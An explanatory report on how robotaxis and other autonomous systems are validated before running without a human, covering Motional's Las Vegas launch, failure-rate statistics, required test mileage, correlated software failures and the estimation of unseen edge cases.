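# Reliability and edge cases in the validation of autonomous systems

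## What must be shown before a system runs without a human

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts on its own in a task where its errors can cause harm. One example is a robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers through city traffic under software control. Developers first run robotaxis with a safety driver, who sits in the car and takes over when the system errs. Eventually the company must decide whether the car can run without one. The answer depends on how often and in what situations the system would fail alone, which is hard to know before anyone has tried it.

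On 2 December 2026, Uber and Motional, which Hyundai Motor Group controls, removed the safety drivers from their Las Vegas robotaxis. They had offered rides with a human at the wheel since March, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. The driverless service began with fewer than a dozen cars and covered the Strip, downtown and the shopping districts, but not the airport or highways, according to CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas*. Motional had logged more than 1 million autonomous miles in the city, some of them with safety operators aboard, and declined to disclose the driverless share. That share matters because miles with a safety driver measure the car and the driver together. When the driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, no crash is recorded, and engineers have to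 estimate what the car would have done.

At Motional, a Safety Review Board decides whether each deployment goes ahead and accepts the remaining risk, according to the company's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026). The board also approves the safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. TÜV SÜD, an independent testing body, reviewed Motional's safety-case programme and confirmed that it follows an industry best practice, according to Megamodo's *Robotaxi Hyundai IONIQ 5 senza conducente su Uber a Las Vegas* (2026). Uber also reviews its partners' safety plans, but its guidelines state that this review does not determine whether a vehicle is safe enough to operate in public, which remains the partner's responsibility (Uber, 2025).

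Removing the human driver can be a mistake, and so can keeping one. If the driver is removed too early, errors that a person would have caught affect other road users. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged the person about 20 feet. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts this crash among the incidents that eroded trust in the technology as a whole.

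The harm from keeping the driver too long is harder to see. A service that pays a driver for every car grows slowly, so a system that already crashes less often than people do would replace few human-driven miles and prevent few crashes. The company may also run out of money before it can remove the driver. EV Design & Manufacturing reported that Motional planned a driverless service with Lyft for 2023. Motional gave driverless rides to pre-selected passengers that year, but in 2024 it halted commercial operations, cut roughly 40% of its workforce and lost the funding of its co-founder Aptiv, according to The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026).

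### Automation levels and operating domains

The engineering society SAE grades driving automation in numbered levels. At Level 2, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. A Level 4 system needs no human to monitor it, as long as it stays within the conditions its designers intended.

An automation level describes how the driving is meant to be divided between human and system, not who is sitting in the car. Motional's cars ran a Level 4 system from March to December with a human at the wheel. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater designed for driverless service, appears under both Level 2 and Level 4 in the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article that its staff produced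 partly with AI, four of the eight crashes came from the robotaxi service in Austin and count as Level 4, although one of the cars had a safety monitor aboard. The other four involved test cars with human drivers and count as Level 2.

Driverless operation means operation with no human in the vehicle who can take over. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calls it "rider-only". People elsewhere may still help through remote assistance, by answering the vehicle's questions or suggesting a path. Motional's remote agents, for instance, can tell a car to avoid a road, but they never drive it, and the software remains responsible for each manoeuvre.

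A Level 4 system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places, roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it is meant to work. How much a company has to prove depends on the ODD. Motional left out highways and the airport, so it did not have to show that its cars can merge at speed or find a kerb at a crowded terminal. It still had to include the heavy pedestrian traffic of the Strip and the sandstorms that its test cars have met in Las Vegas. Uber distinguishes the wider domain for which a developer designs a vehicle from the narrower one in which the vehicle first carries passengers. When a Motional car meets something outside its domain, the car or a remote agent can start a minimal risk manoeuvre, an automatic move to a safe state, usually a stop.

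### Capability, reliability, safety and confidence

Capability is whether a system can do a task at all. A car that has turned left across traffic once, on a clear morning, has shown that capability.

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly when it has to. Tech Brew quoted Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data for carmakers, as saying that the industry must reach about 99.997% rather than 99.9%. He did not say what the figure is a percentage of, so it is hard to interpret. If it applies to rides, a service that gives 500,000 rides a week would have 500 failed rides a week at 99.9% and 15 at 99.997%.

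For that reason engineers prefer a failure rate, which is the number of failures of a stated severity per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred, and companies usually count it in miles. Waymo's rate, for example, is 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The right measure of exposure depends on the harm. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found from the state regulator's data that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Those miles count as exposure for harm to pedestrians but not for harm to passengers.

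The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Motional claims more than 2 million autonomous miles without an "at-fault" incident. This doesn't rule out incidents where someone else was at fault, so the figure cannot be compared with Waymo's.

Safety concerns how often failure harms someone, and how badly. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) defines risk as the combination of a hazard's consequence and its likelihood, and adds that either one alone may make a risk unacceptable. In September 2026 a Cybercab with a passenger aboard drove over a raised edge in a car park, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb at up to 3 mph. This failure hurt nobody, but the same error at 40 mph, with people on the pavement, could have caused serious harm.

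Designers can trade reliability for safety. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes an arrangement in which machine-learning software drives the car while a simpler, conventional program monitors it and shuts it down whenever its output looks unsafe. Many errors in the driving software then lead to an unwanted stop, so the car completes fewer trips but injures fewer people, as long as stopping is safe. Because stopping is often unsafe, the paper adds a short "safing mission" in which the car uses its last few seconds of automated driving to reach the side of the road or stop in its lane.

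Confidence, meaning how well the failure rate is known, can be low even when a system has a good record. In July 2026 Tesla cited more than 380,000 miles without a safety driver and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By 18 October the total had passed 3.1 million miles, still with no injuries. Tesla estimates that over that distance human drivers would have had an average of 9.1 injury crashes and struck slightly more than 0.5 pedestrians or cyclists, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

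Those estimates allow a rough check, assuming they are right and crashes are independent. In July the human figure would have been about one injury crash, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of a clean record. By October that chance would have fallen to one in several thousand, so the record had begun to provide evidence that the fleet was safer than human drivers on injury crashes. It still provided very little evidence about the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, because a fleet exactly as dangerous to them as human drivers would more likely than not have hit none.

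### Verification and validation

Engineers verify whether a system meets its specification, then validate whether a system that meets it is fit for its intended use. Motional takes its definition of validation from the standard ISO 15288, which requires objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. If the specification requires a car to stop within a certain distance from 30 mph, engineers can verify this on a closed track. Validation must establish whether that distance is short enough for the Las Vegas Strip on a Saturday night.

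The traditional V model pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. Engineers write requirements for the whole system, break them down into specifications for components and then for code, and test upwards again from the code to the finished product. Koopman and Wagner argue that machine learning disrupts this process at the requirements stage. Nobody specifies what every pedestrian looks like, so the training data stand in for the requirements, and no one can say whether the data are complete. If a moderately rare case is missing, a self-driving car may mishandle it, and no check against a written specification will reveal the gap. Engineers must then rely more on validation, particularly on evidence from operation.

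### Where driverless services operate in late 2026

Waymo has by far the most driverless exposure of the US operators with published figures. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It also opened in Las Vegas that month. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week earlier in 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*), and it was aiming for more than 1 million a week by the end of the year (Claims Journal, 2026). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September.

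In mid-November, Tesla had more vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas than Waymo, 1,507 against 1,321. Because a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders, as Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes, mileage gives a better idea of scale.

| Operator | Driverless miles | Vehicles | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million to the end of June 2026, in five cities (El Español) | 4,000 (The Straits Times) | 15 US cities |
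| Tesla | 3.1 million, 22 January to 18 October 2026 (TecnoAndroid) | 1,507 registered in Texas (Teslarati) | Mileage from six cities in Texas and Florida |
| Motional | Undisclosed part of more than 1 million in Las Vegas (CNA) | Fewer than a dozen at launch | Parts of Las Vegas |

Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so it covers Tesla's nine-month total in less than a week. Amazon's Zoox also carries passengers in Las Vegas, Baidu's Apollo Go operates in Wuhan and other Chinese cities, and trucking companies run driverless freight on some US interstates.

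### Two claims about why validation is slow, and their rivals

Motional says it drives on public roads to support statistical inferences about risk and to encounter situations that other kinds of test could not address. Each purpose implies a claim about why the decision to remove the driver takes so long, and neither should be taken for granted.

One claim is that proving a low failure rate requires running the system for too long. New York's taxis had one crash causing death or serious injury per 134 million miles in 2015. Koopman and Wagner calculated that a developer would need about 400 million test miles without such a crash to be 95% confident of matching that rate. Motional's million miles in Las Vegas fall far short. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are much closer, but most operators cannot wait for such a total, and Waymo accumulated those miles after it had removed the driver. The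 claim fails if simulation, track tests or the rate of minor incidents can substitute for most of the missing miles.

Developers also cannot list the rare failure situations in advance. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. He compared trying to gather every such edge case to collecting Pokémon, and said it fails because new situations keep arising. He proposes software that can reason about unfamiliar scenes.

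There is evidence against giving rare cases so much weight. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. Waymo's cars have also had trouble with school buses, which are common. But a count of all crashes does not settle the question, because it treats minor and fatal crashes equally.

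Slow deployment may also have causes that have little to do with proof, most obviously cost. Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, told Reuters that nobody has yet made a Level 4 system commercially profitable, and EVMagz reported her explanation that the company paused for so long because it lacked "an affordable solution that could generalize and scale globally". Generalising to new places, however, is partly the edge-case problem again. Motional removed its safety drivers without having solved the cost problem. Cost seems to limit the size of its fleet more than it delayed that decision, since expansion depends on a new vehicle platform and cheaper sensors and computing.

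Regulation can determine whether a system may run without a human. Tesla runs without a safety driver in Texas but must keep one in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's cars already operate without one there, so the obstacle is Tesla's own legal position, not a general ban. According to slides by NHTSA (2025), a vehicle that does not meet federal design standards needs an exemption before commercial use, and states may add permits, registration and limits on the ODD. Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides within months, but progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Where regulators ask for evidence of safety before granting a permit, a delay that looks regulatory may be due to the difficulty of validating the system.

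In a survey cited by Liu and colleagues, only 13% of US drivers said they trusted riding in an autonomous vehicle. Waymo's ridership still grew tenfold in about two years, so distrust has not yet stopped Waymo from finding customers, though it may still affect the company through politics. Sriram reports in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that Michael Brous, Lyft's finance chief, expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to reach meaningful scale. Brous blamed hardware, regulation, operations and a backlash against AI over data centres and jobs. He did not list proof of safety, but Lyft services Waymo's cars in Nashville, which were already running without drivers, and the obstacles to expanding an approved fleet may differ from the obstacles to getting approval.

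## How much operation it takes to prove a low failure rate

The simplest evidence that a system rarely fails is a long period of operation without a failure. Reliability engineers have a standard formula for how long that period must be. The formula is based only on distance driven, so it gives the distance that a developer with no other evidence would have to drive.

### The failure-free test

Let F be the probability that a car fails in any one mile, where failing might mean killing someone. The car gets through a mile without failing with probability 1 − F. If every mile carries the same risk and the miles are independent, it gets through n miles with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. A car with a failure rate of F or worse would therefore produce n clean miles at most that often. The confidence C that a clean run supports is the remainder:

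C = 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

Solving for the number of miles gives:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

When F is very small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and at 95% confidence ln(1 − C) is about −3. The test length is then about 3/F, or three times the average distance between failures at the rate the developer wants to rule out. Koopman and Wagner's figure of 400 million miles for New York taxis comes from applying this rule to a rate of one serious crash per 134 million miles.

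A confidence of 95% means that the test would wrongly pass a car with a failure rate of exactly F one time in 20. It is not the probability that the car meets the target. Finding that probability requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it using the car's record. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives this calculation for an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the system. After any period without failure, such an observer should give even odds that the next failure will come within a further period of the same length. For this observer, a car that has driven 300 million miles without a fatal crash has a 50% chance of having one in the next 300 million.

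The test also rejects many fleets whose true failure rate is below F. A fleet with a true rate of F/2 has only about a 22% chance of covering 3/F miles without a failure, and a fleet with a rate of F/10 has about a 74% chance. If a fleet fails once, its developer needs about 4.7/F miles in total to support the same claim.

### Deaths, injuries and crashes

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of human driving in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of the report, Google's 55-vehicle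 fleet, which later became Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million autonomous miles in six years, nearly always with trained operators at the wheel.

Since real cars will eventually kill someone, Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive before anyone can estimate its death rate with reasonable precision. The estimate is the number of deaths, x, divided by the miles driven. Its 95% margin of error, as a fraction of the estimate, is about 1.96/√x. For a margin of 20%, x must be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and kill about 96 people, before a developer could know its rate that precisely.

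The policy question is usually whether the cars are better than human drivers. Suppose the fleet's true death rate, λ, is 20% below the human rate, H. The miles needed to show that it is lower are:

n = λ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (H − λ))²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real improvement. About 5 billion miles give a power of only 50%. For a power of 80%, z₂ is 0.842 and the distance rises to just over 11 billion miles. The gap H − λ is squared in the denominator, so smaller improvements take far more miles to prove. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

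Large improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate. The formula relies on an approximation that becomes poor below about 30 expected deaths, but an exact Poisson calculation can replace it. At the same confidence and power, a fleet with half the human death rate would need to drive about 1.8 billion miles, and a fleet with a rate 80% lower than the human one would need about 580 million. Even 580 million miles would take the RAND report's 100 cars more than 25 years.

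Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so proving a low rate of them takes proportionally fewer miles. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results at 95% confidence, with the time their 100-car fleet would take to drive the required miles.

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher | Miles to know the rate to within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% lower, with 80% power |
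|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million (2 months) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million (1 month) | 51 million (2.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

All of these figures assume that the human rate is a known constant. Kalra and Paddock consider this optimistic, because police records miss many injuries and crashes, and the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because vehicles improved. Waymo has shown with its own data on airbag crashes that once the human benchmark covers more than about 100 million miles, adding more human miles barely changes the result, because nearly all the random error comes from the driverless fleet's smaller sample. But a larger human sample does not correct for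 unreported crashes or a changing human rate.

Regulators could also set a lower standard, admitting cars shown to be at most slightly worse than human drivers while expecting them to be better. Developers could then run a non-inferiority test, which Kalra and Paddock note might take fewer miles.

### The aviation target of one failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers had faced the same problem more than two decades earlier. Ladkin (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, that the RAND report reaches the same conclusion as two 1993 papers on aerospace software but cites neither.

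Both papers address the requirement that critical systems on civil transport aircraft cause fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, or one in a billion hours. This target is less extreme than it sounds. Each aircraft carries many critical systems, and Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that a single system that just met the target would have about a one in ten chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year lifetime.

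By the 3/F rule, a manufacturer would need 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate a rate below one failure per billion hours at 95% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini used a Bayesian analysis to show that even a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failure requires a billion failure-free hours first. They found that only very strong prior beliefs would reduce the hours needed, and that those beliefs would themselves need scientific support.

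In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a slightly stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. An estimate requires at least one observed failure, and they calculated that testers with one unit would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see one. With 10,000 units the wait would still be 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers rarely have more than ten.

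Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 1.3 years of testing would be enough for a program that receives one input a day, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, which leaves no idle time to skip. Both papers also report that projecting reliability from debugging results is not enough to prove a low failure rate.

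Littlewood and Strigini quote certification guidance for airliner software that sets no numerical limit on software errors, because its drafters did not trust any available method of estimating them. The guidance relies instead on good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini consider far short of the assurance needed. British nuclear guidelines, by contrast, told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

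### Why redundant programs may fail together

Redundancy seems to reduce the testing needed to prove a low failure rate. Suppose three teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system follows the majority whenever the outputs differ. If each program errs once in a million executions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two err together is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution a second, the system's probability of failure would be about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testers would only need to measure each program's error rate of one in a million, which is feasible.

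The reduction in testing comes entirely from assuming that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that without this assumption, the same three programs could give the system any failure probability from zero to about one in 100 over that hour. Testers would have to measure directly how often two programs err together. Because that rate must also be extremely low, measuring it would require the same impossible test as before.

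Hardware faults can plausibly be independent when engineers keep the components physically and electrically apart, but programming errors come from human reasoning, and programmers reason in similar ways. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the next program is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

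Years of testing can fail to reveal such a dependence. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they took this as proof of independence, they would claim a failure rate about 300 times too low.

Redundancy still makes systems more reliable, but in the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini review, the improvement over single versions was much smaller than it would have been if the versions had failed independently. The same caution applies to the simple program, described earlier, that monitors the machine-learning software driving a car. These two programs differ more than three versions of one specification do, which should help. But both may fail in a situation that the monitor's engineers overlooked and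 that was also missing from the training data.

### Where the assumptions break down

The formulas assume that the system stays the same during and after the test, but driverless cars change. In the same mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025) suggested that software updates may come weekly and could invalidate earlier experience. If a company updated its software every week and counted only the miles driven by the current version, a fleet covering 4 million miles a week could barely complete the failure-free test for injuries and could not complete the one for deaths.

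Miles driven before a software update should still count as evidence, because most updates leave most of the software unchanged, but they should not all count in full. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can increase the failure rate by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without a failure arising from it. They also say that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, an observer who started from ignorance should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If this formula is applied to updates, 50 harmless ones in a row would leave about a 2% chance that the next does harm, which is not negligible for a fleet of thousands of cars.

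Testing must also include the same mix of conditions as actual use. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.12 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles in Phoenix and 0.44 in San Francisco, so driving in San Francisco is a considerably harder test. A developer who collected most of its failure-free miles in Phoenix would have weak evidence of safety in San Francisco, and a national average would fit neither city. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to choose the baseline that makes them look best, for example by comparing their miles in easy conditions with human averages that include dangerous ones.

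Independence between miles is probably the easiest of these assumptions to overlook. All the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a situation that one car handles badly may cause the same failure in every car that meets it. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026), gives the example of robotaxis that block intersections during a power cut. A fleet may drive millions of miles between power cuts. For that kind of failure, the number of power cuts is a better measure of exposure than the number of miles, and the fleet may have been through only one or two.

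Strigini (2025) conceded in the mailing-list discussion that the assumptions are normally wrong, but defended the calculation as a best case. If a developer has too little evidence for a safety claim even when every past mile counts in full, the claim is too strong. This argument works against overconfident developers, but it doesn't help a developer who has driven enough miles by this calculation work out how much evidence those miles actually provide.

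### Less severe crashes and larger fleets

Waymo reported statistically significant reductions in Atlanta after 5.4 million driverless miles, with 86% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer airbag crashes than its human benchmark. Injury crashes are common enough, and the difference was large enough, to show up in a small sample. When the RAND report appeared, Automotive Fleet quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability, which was too pessimistic for injuries. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the distance Waymo drove in Atlanta. An equally safe fleet would have had none about 30% of the time, so a record with no such crashes is weak evidence about severe crashes.

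Less severe crashes can therefore show within months that a fleet injures fewer people. Extending that conclusion to deaths requires assuming that the ratio of fatal crashes to minor ones is the same for software as for people, and there is little reason to expect that. Waymo's figures for all its cities to March 2026 show 82% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer serious ones, so a smaller share of its injury crashes were serious than for human drivers. Another company's software might prevent many minor collisions by braking well in ordinary traffic but still fail to recognise a person lying in the road, in which case its injury record would look good until the first deaths.

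The other common reply is that the assumed fleet is too small. Jones (2025), in the mailing-list discussion, called the 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Real fleets have grown, but not to that size. Waymo (2026) reported driving over 4 million miles a week in March, roughly ten times the pace of the RAND report's imaginary fleet. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months. The 580 million needed to confirm an 80% cut in deaths would take less than three years, but the 11 billion for a 20% cut would still take about half a century.

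Because of its growth, one company may thus soon be able to show that its cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, provided the cars are much safer and its older miles still count as evidence. But Koopman wrote in 2026 that no company yet had enough data for a statistically credible conclusion about fatality rates.

Strigini replied to Jones that the RAND report concerns an earlier decision, whether to allow mass operation at all. A large fleet can show that it has been safe only after someone has let it operate. He compared this with aviation, where regulators know from statistics that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but when they certify a new type, they must judge whether it will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design. Motional was in a similar position in Las Vegas. Even if it had run a dozen cars day and night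 at 25 mph, it would have needed more than a century to drive 275 million miles.

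## What an edge case is and why new ones keep appearing

A failure rate combines failures from every kind of situation. A robotaxi that fails once per million miles may have trouble with a few situations that recur, or with many thousands that are each very rare. Engineers can find and fix the recurring ones during testing, but most of the rare ones will first appear after the car starts operating without a safety driver.

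### Edge cases, corner cases and unfamiliar inputs

An edge case is a rare operating situation that an autonomous system may handle wrongly because its design or training did not cover it. Other definitions exist, and the survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) found no unified one. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black add that a situation stops being an edge case once engineers have identified and handled it.

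A corner case is a rare combination of ordinary conditions, such as an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Engineers should expect each of these conditions. If the car can handle all of them together without special design work, the combination is a corner case but not an edge case.

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data that engineers used to train the system. If they collected those data only in dry weather, camera images of rain are out of distribution. A rare situation need not be out of distribution. For example, spilled oil sometimes makes a dry road slippery, and a sample of dry-weather driving may lack such a spill by chance. Collecting more data in dry weather would eventually capture an oil spill but not rain.

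Some situations are simply difficult and common, so the car meets them often and still handles them badly.

*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (Koopman, 2026) asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. The scene is a corner case because it combines ordinary things, namely rain, a child, a yellow coat and red lights. It is also an edge case if the car might fail to recognise the child. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. For that system, a yellow coat was enough to cause the failure, even without the red lights.

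Tech Brew reported that many robotaxi mishaps, including those around stopped school buses, do not count as edge cases because the situations are common. Koopman disagrees. His 2026 essay defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road, and counts any mistake by a car with no equipment fault as an edge case by definition. This definition suits an engineer looking for gaps in the data, but it groups failures that a test fleet should meet in its first month with failures that it could hardly have met. If an edge case must be rare, a stopped school bus is a common case that is difficult to handle.

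A flooded road is an edge case because it is rare in most places, and it is out of distribution for a system trained only on dry and rainy days. It is not a corner case, because only one condition, the depth of the water, is extreme. If the developer trains the system on enough floods, the next one is no longer out of distribution. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define a corner case by the training data, as an observation whose probability under that data is close to zero, which most others call out of distribution. They point out that an earlier classification lists traffic jams as anomalies, although BMW and Daimler have automated driving systems that operate only in traffic jams.

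### Known and unknown hazards

The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, for example because a sensor cannot perceive something well enough or because the specification omits an uncommon road sign. It classifies scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour.

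| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Developers change the system until the probability of hazardous behaviour is acceptable | No change needed |
| Unknown | Developers must show through testing and statistics that the remaining risk is low enough | Harmless, though nobody has confirmed it |

School buses are now a known hazard for self-driving cars, but kangaroos were once an unknown one. According to Koopman's blog post *Coverage Driven Metrics* (2020), a self-driving test car in Australia misjudged the distance to kangaroos because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. Simulation would not have revealed the problem unless someone had thought to include kangaroos.

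Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of each area in the standard's diagram represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A developer who moves a thousand scenarios from unknown to known may therefore have reduced the risk a great deal or hardly at all, and the standard gives little help in telling which. According to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur. The standard does require developers to define, before release, how they will monitor the system in operation, because new hazards may be discovered and traffic rules may change.

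Koopman argues in a post that finding and fixing cases one by one works well for driver assistance. If a system catches nine out of ten driver mistakes and does no harm on the tenth, it has helped. A driverless car has to handle everything itself, so the situations its developers missed matter far more.

### Two fleets with the same failure rate

How much fixing failures helps depends on how many kinds of failure there are. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, shows this with two examples. In each, a developer drives 1 billion test miles and meets an unsafe surprise about once per million miles, for a total of about 1,000 surprises.

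Suppose there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In a billion-mile test, each kind appears about ten times. The chance of missing any one kind is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so the developer almost certainly sees all 100, and if every fix works, none remain.

Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The chance that a given kind appears during the test is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁰¹, or about 1%. The developer sees about 1,000 kinds, nearly all of them only once, and fixes them. The other 99,000 kinds still cause a surprise every 1.01 million miles, so the fixes have reduced the rate of surprises by only about 1%. To halve the original rate, the developer would have to drive about 69 billion miles, which would take nearly 350 years at Waymo's current pace.

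The example with 100,000 kinds has a heavy tail, meaning that very many kinds of event, each very rare, together make up a large share of all events. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide about the real world. The two examples are deliberately extreme, whereas real surprises vary in frequency, so some fixes help much more than others. In his 2026 essay, Koopman says a developer has to find enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, not every one. He thinks this is easily a decade away for robotaxis, if it is possible at all.

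Even if the tail of rare events were short, new edge cases would appear because the world changes. Electric scooters were new to driving software when they first arrived, although they soon became common. Expanding to another city also introduces edge cases, since each city has its own habits and events. Koopman's examples include students running across a busy road just before classes start and residents putting out chairs to reserve parking spaces.

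### Estimating how many failures are still unseen

A developer cannot count kinds of failure that it has never seen, but it can estimate how often they will occur. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to Böhme's *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing. If n is the number of failures in the log and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once, then:

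chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

If a failure in the log had happened last, it would have been new only when its kind appears nowhere else in the log. The fraction f₁/n is therefore the share of failures that would have been new. If failures are independent and conditions stay the same, the probability that the next failure is new should be about f₁/n.

With Koopman's 100 kinds, nearly every kind appears several times, so f₁ and the estimate are both almost certainly zero. With his 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 failures are the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 0.99. Dividing 990 by the billion test miles instead gives one new kind of surprise per 1.01 million miles. Koopman's calculation gave the same figure but required knowing the number of kinds, while the Good–Turing estimate can be computed from the log alone.

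An estimate of how likely new kinds of failure are depends on what counts as one kind. An engineer could record "failed to recognise a pedestrian" as a single kind or divide it by clothing, weather and lighting. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the effect with data from body-worn motion sensors. It divides the data into 14 states by activity, then 44 by adding the sensor's tilt, then 78 by adding the intensity of movement. With each division, more of the probability fell on states that the data barely covered. A company could therefore make its estimate look better by using broader categories. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to limit this by counting a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes would not have dealt with it.

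Failures that affect many cars at once, such as those during a power cut, can also make the estimate too low, because n rises with every car but f₁ does not. Counting each such event once would be better.

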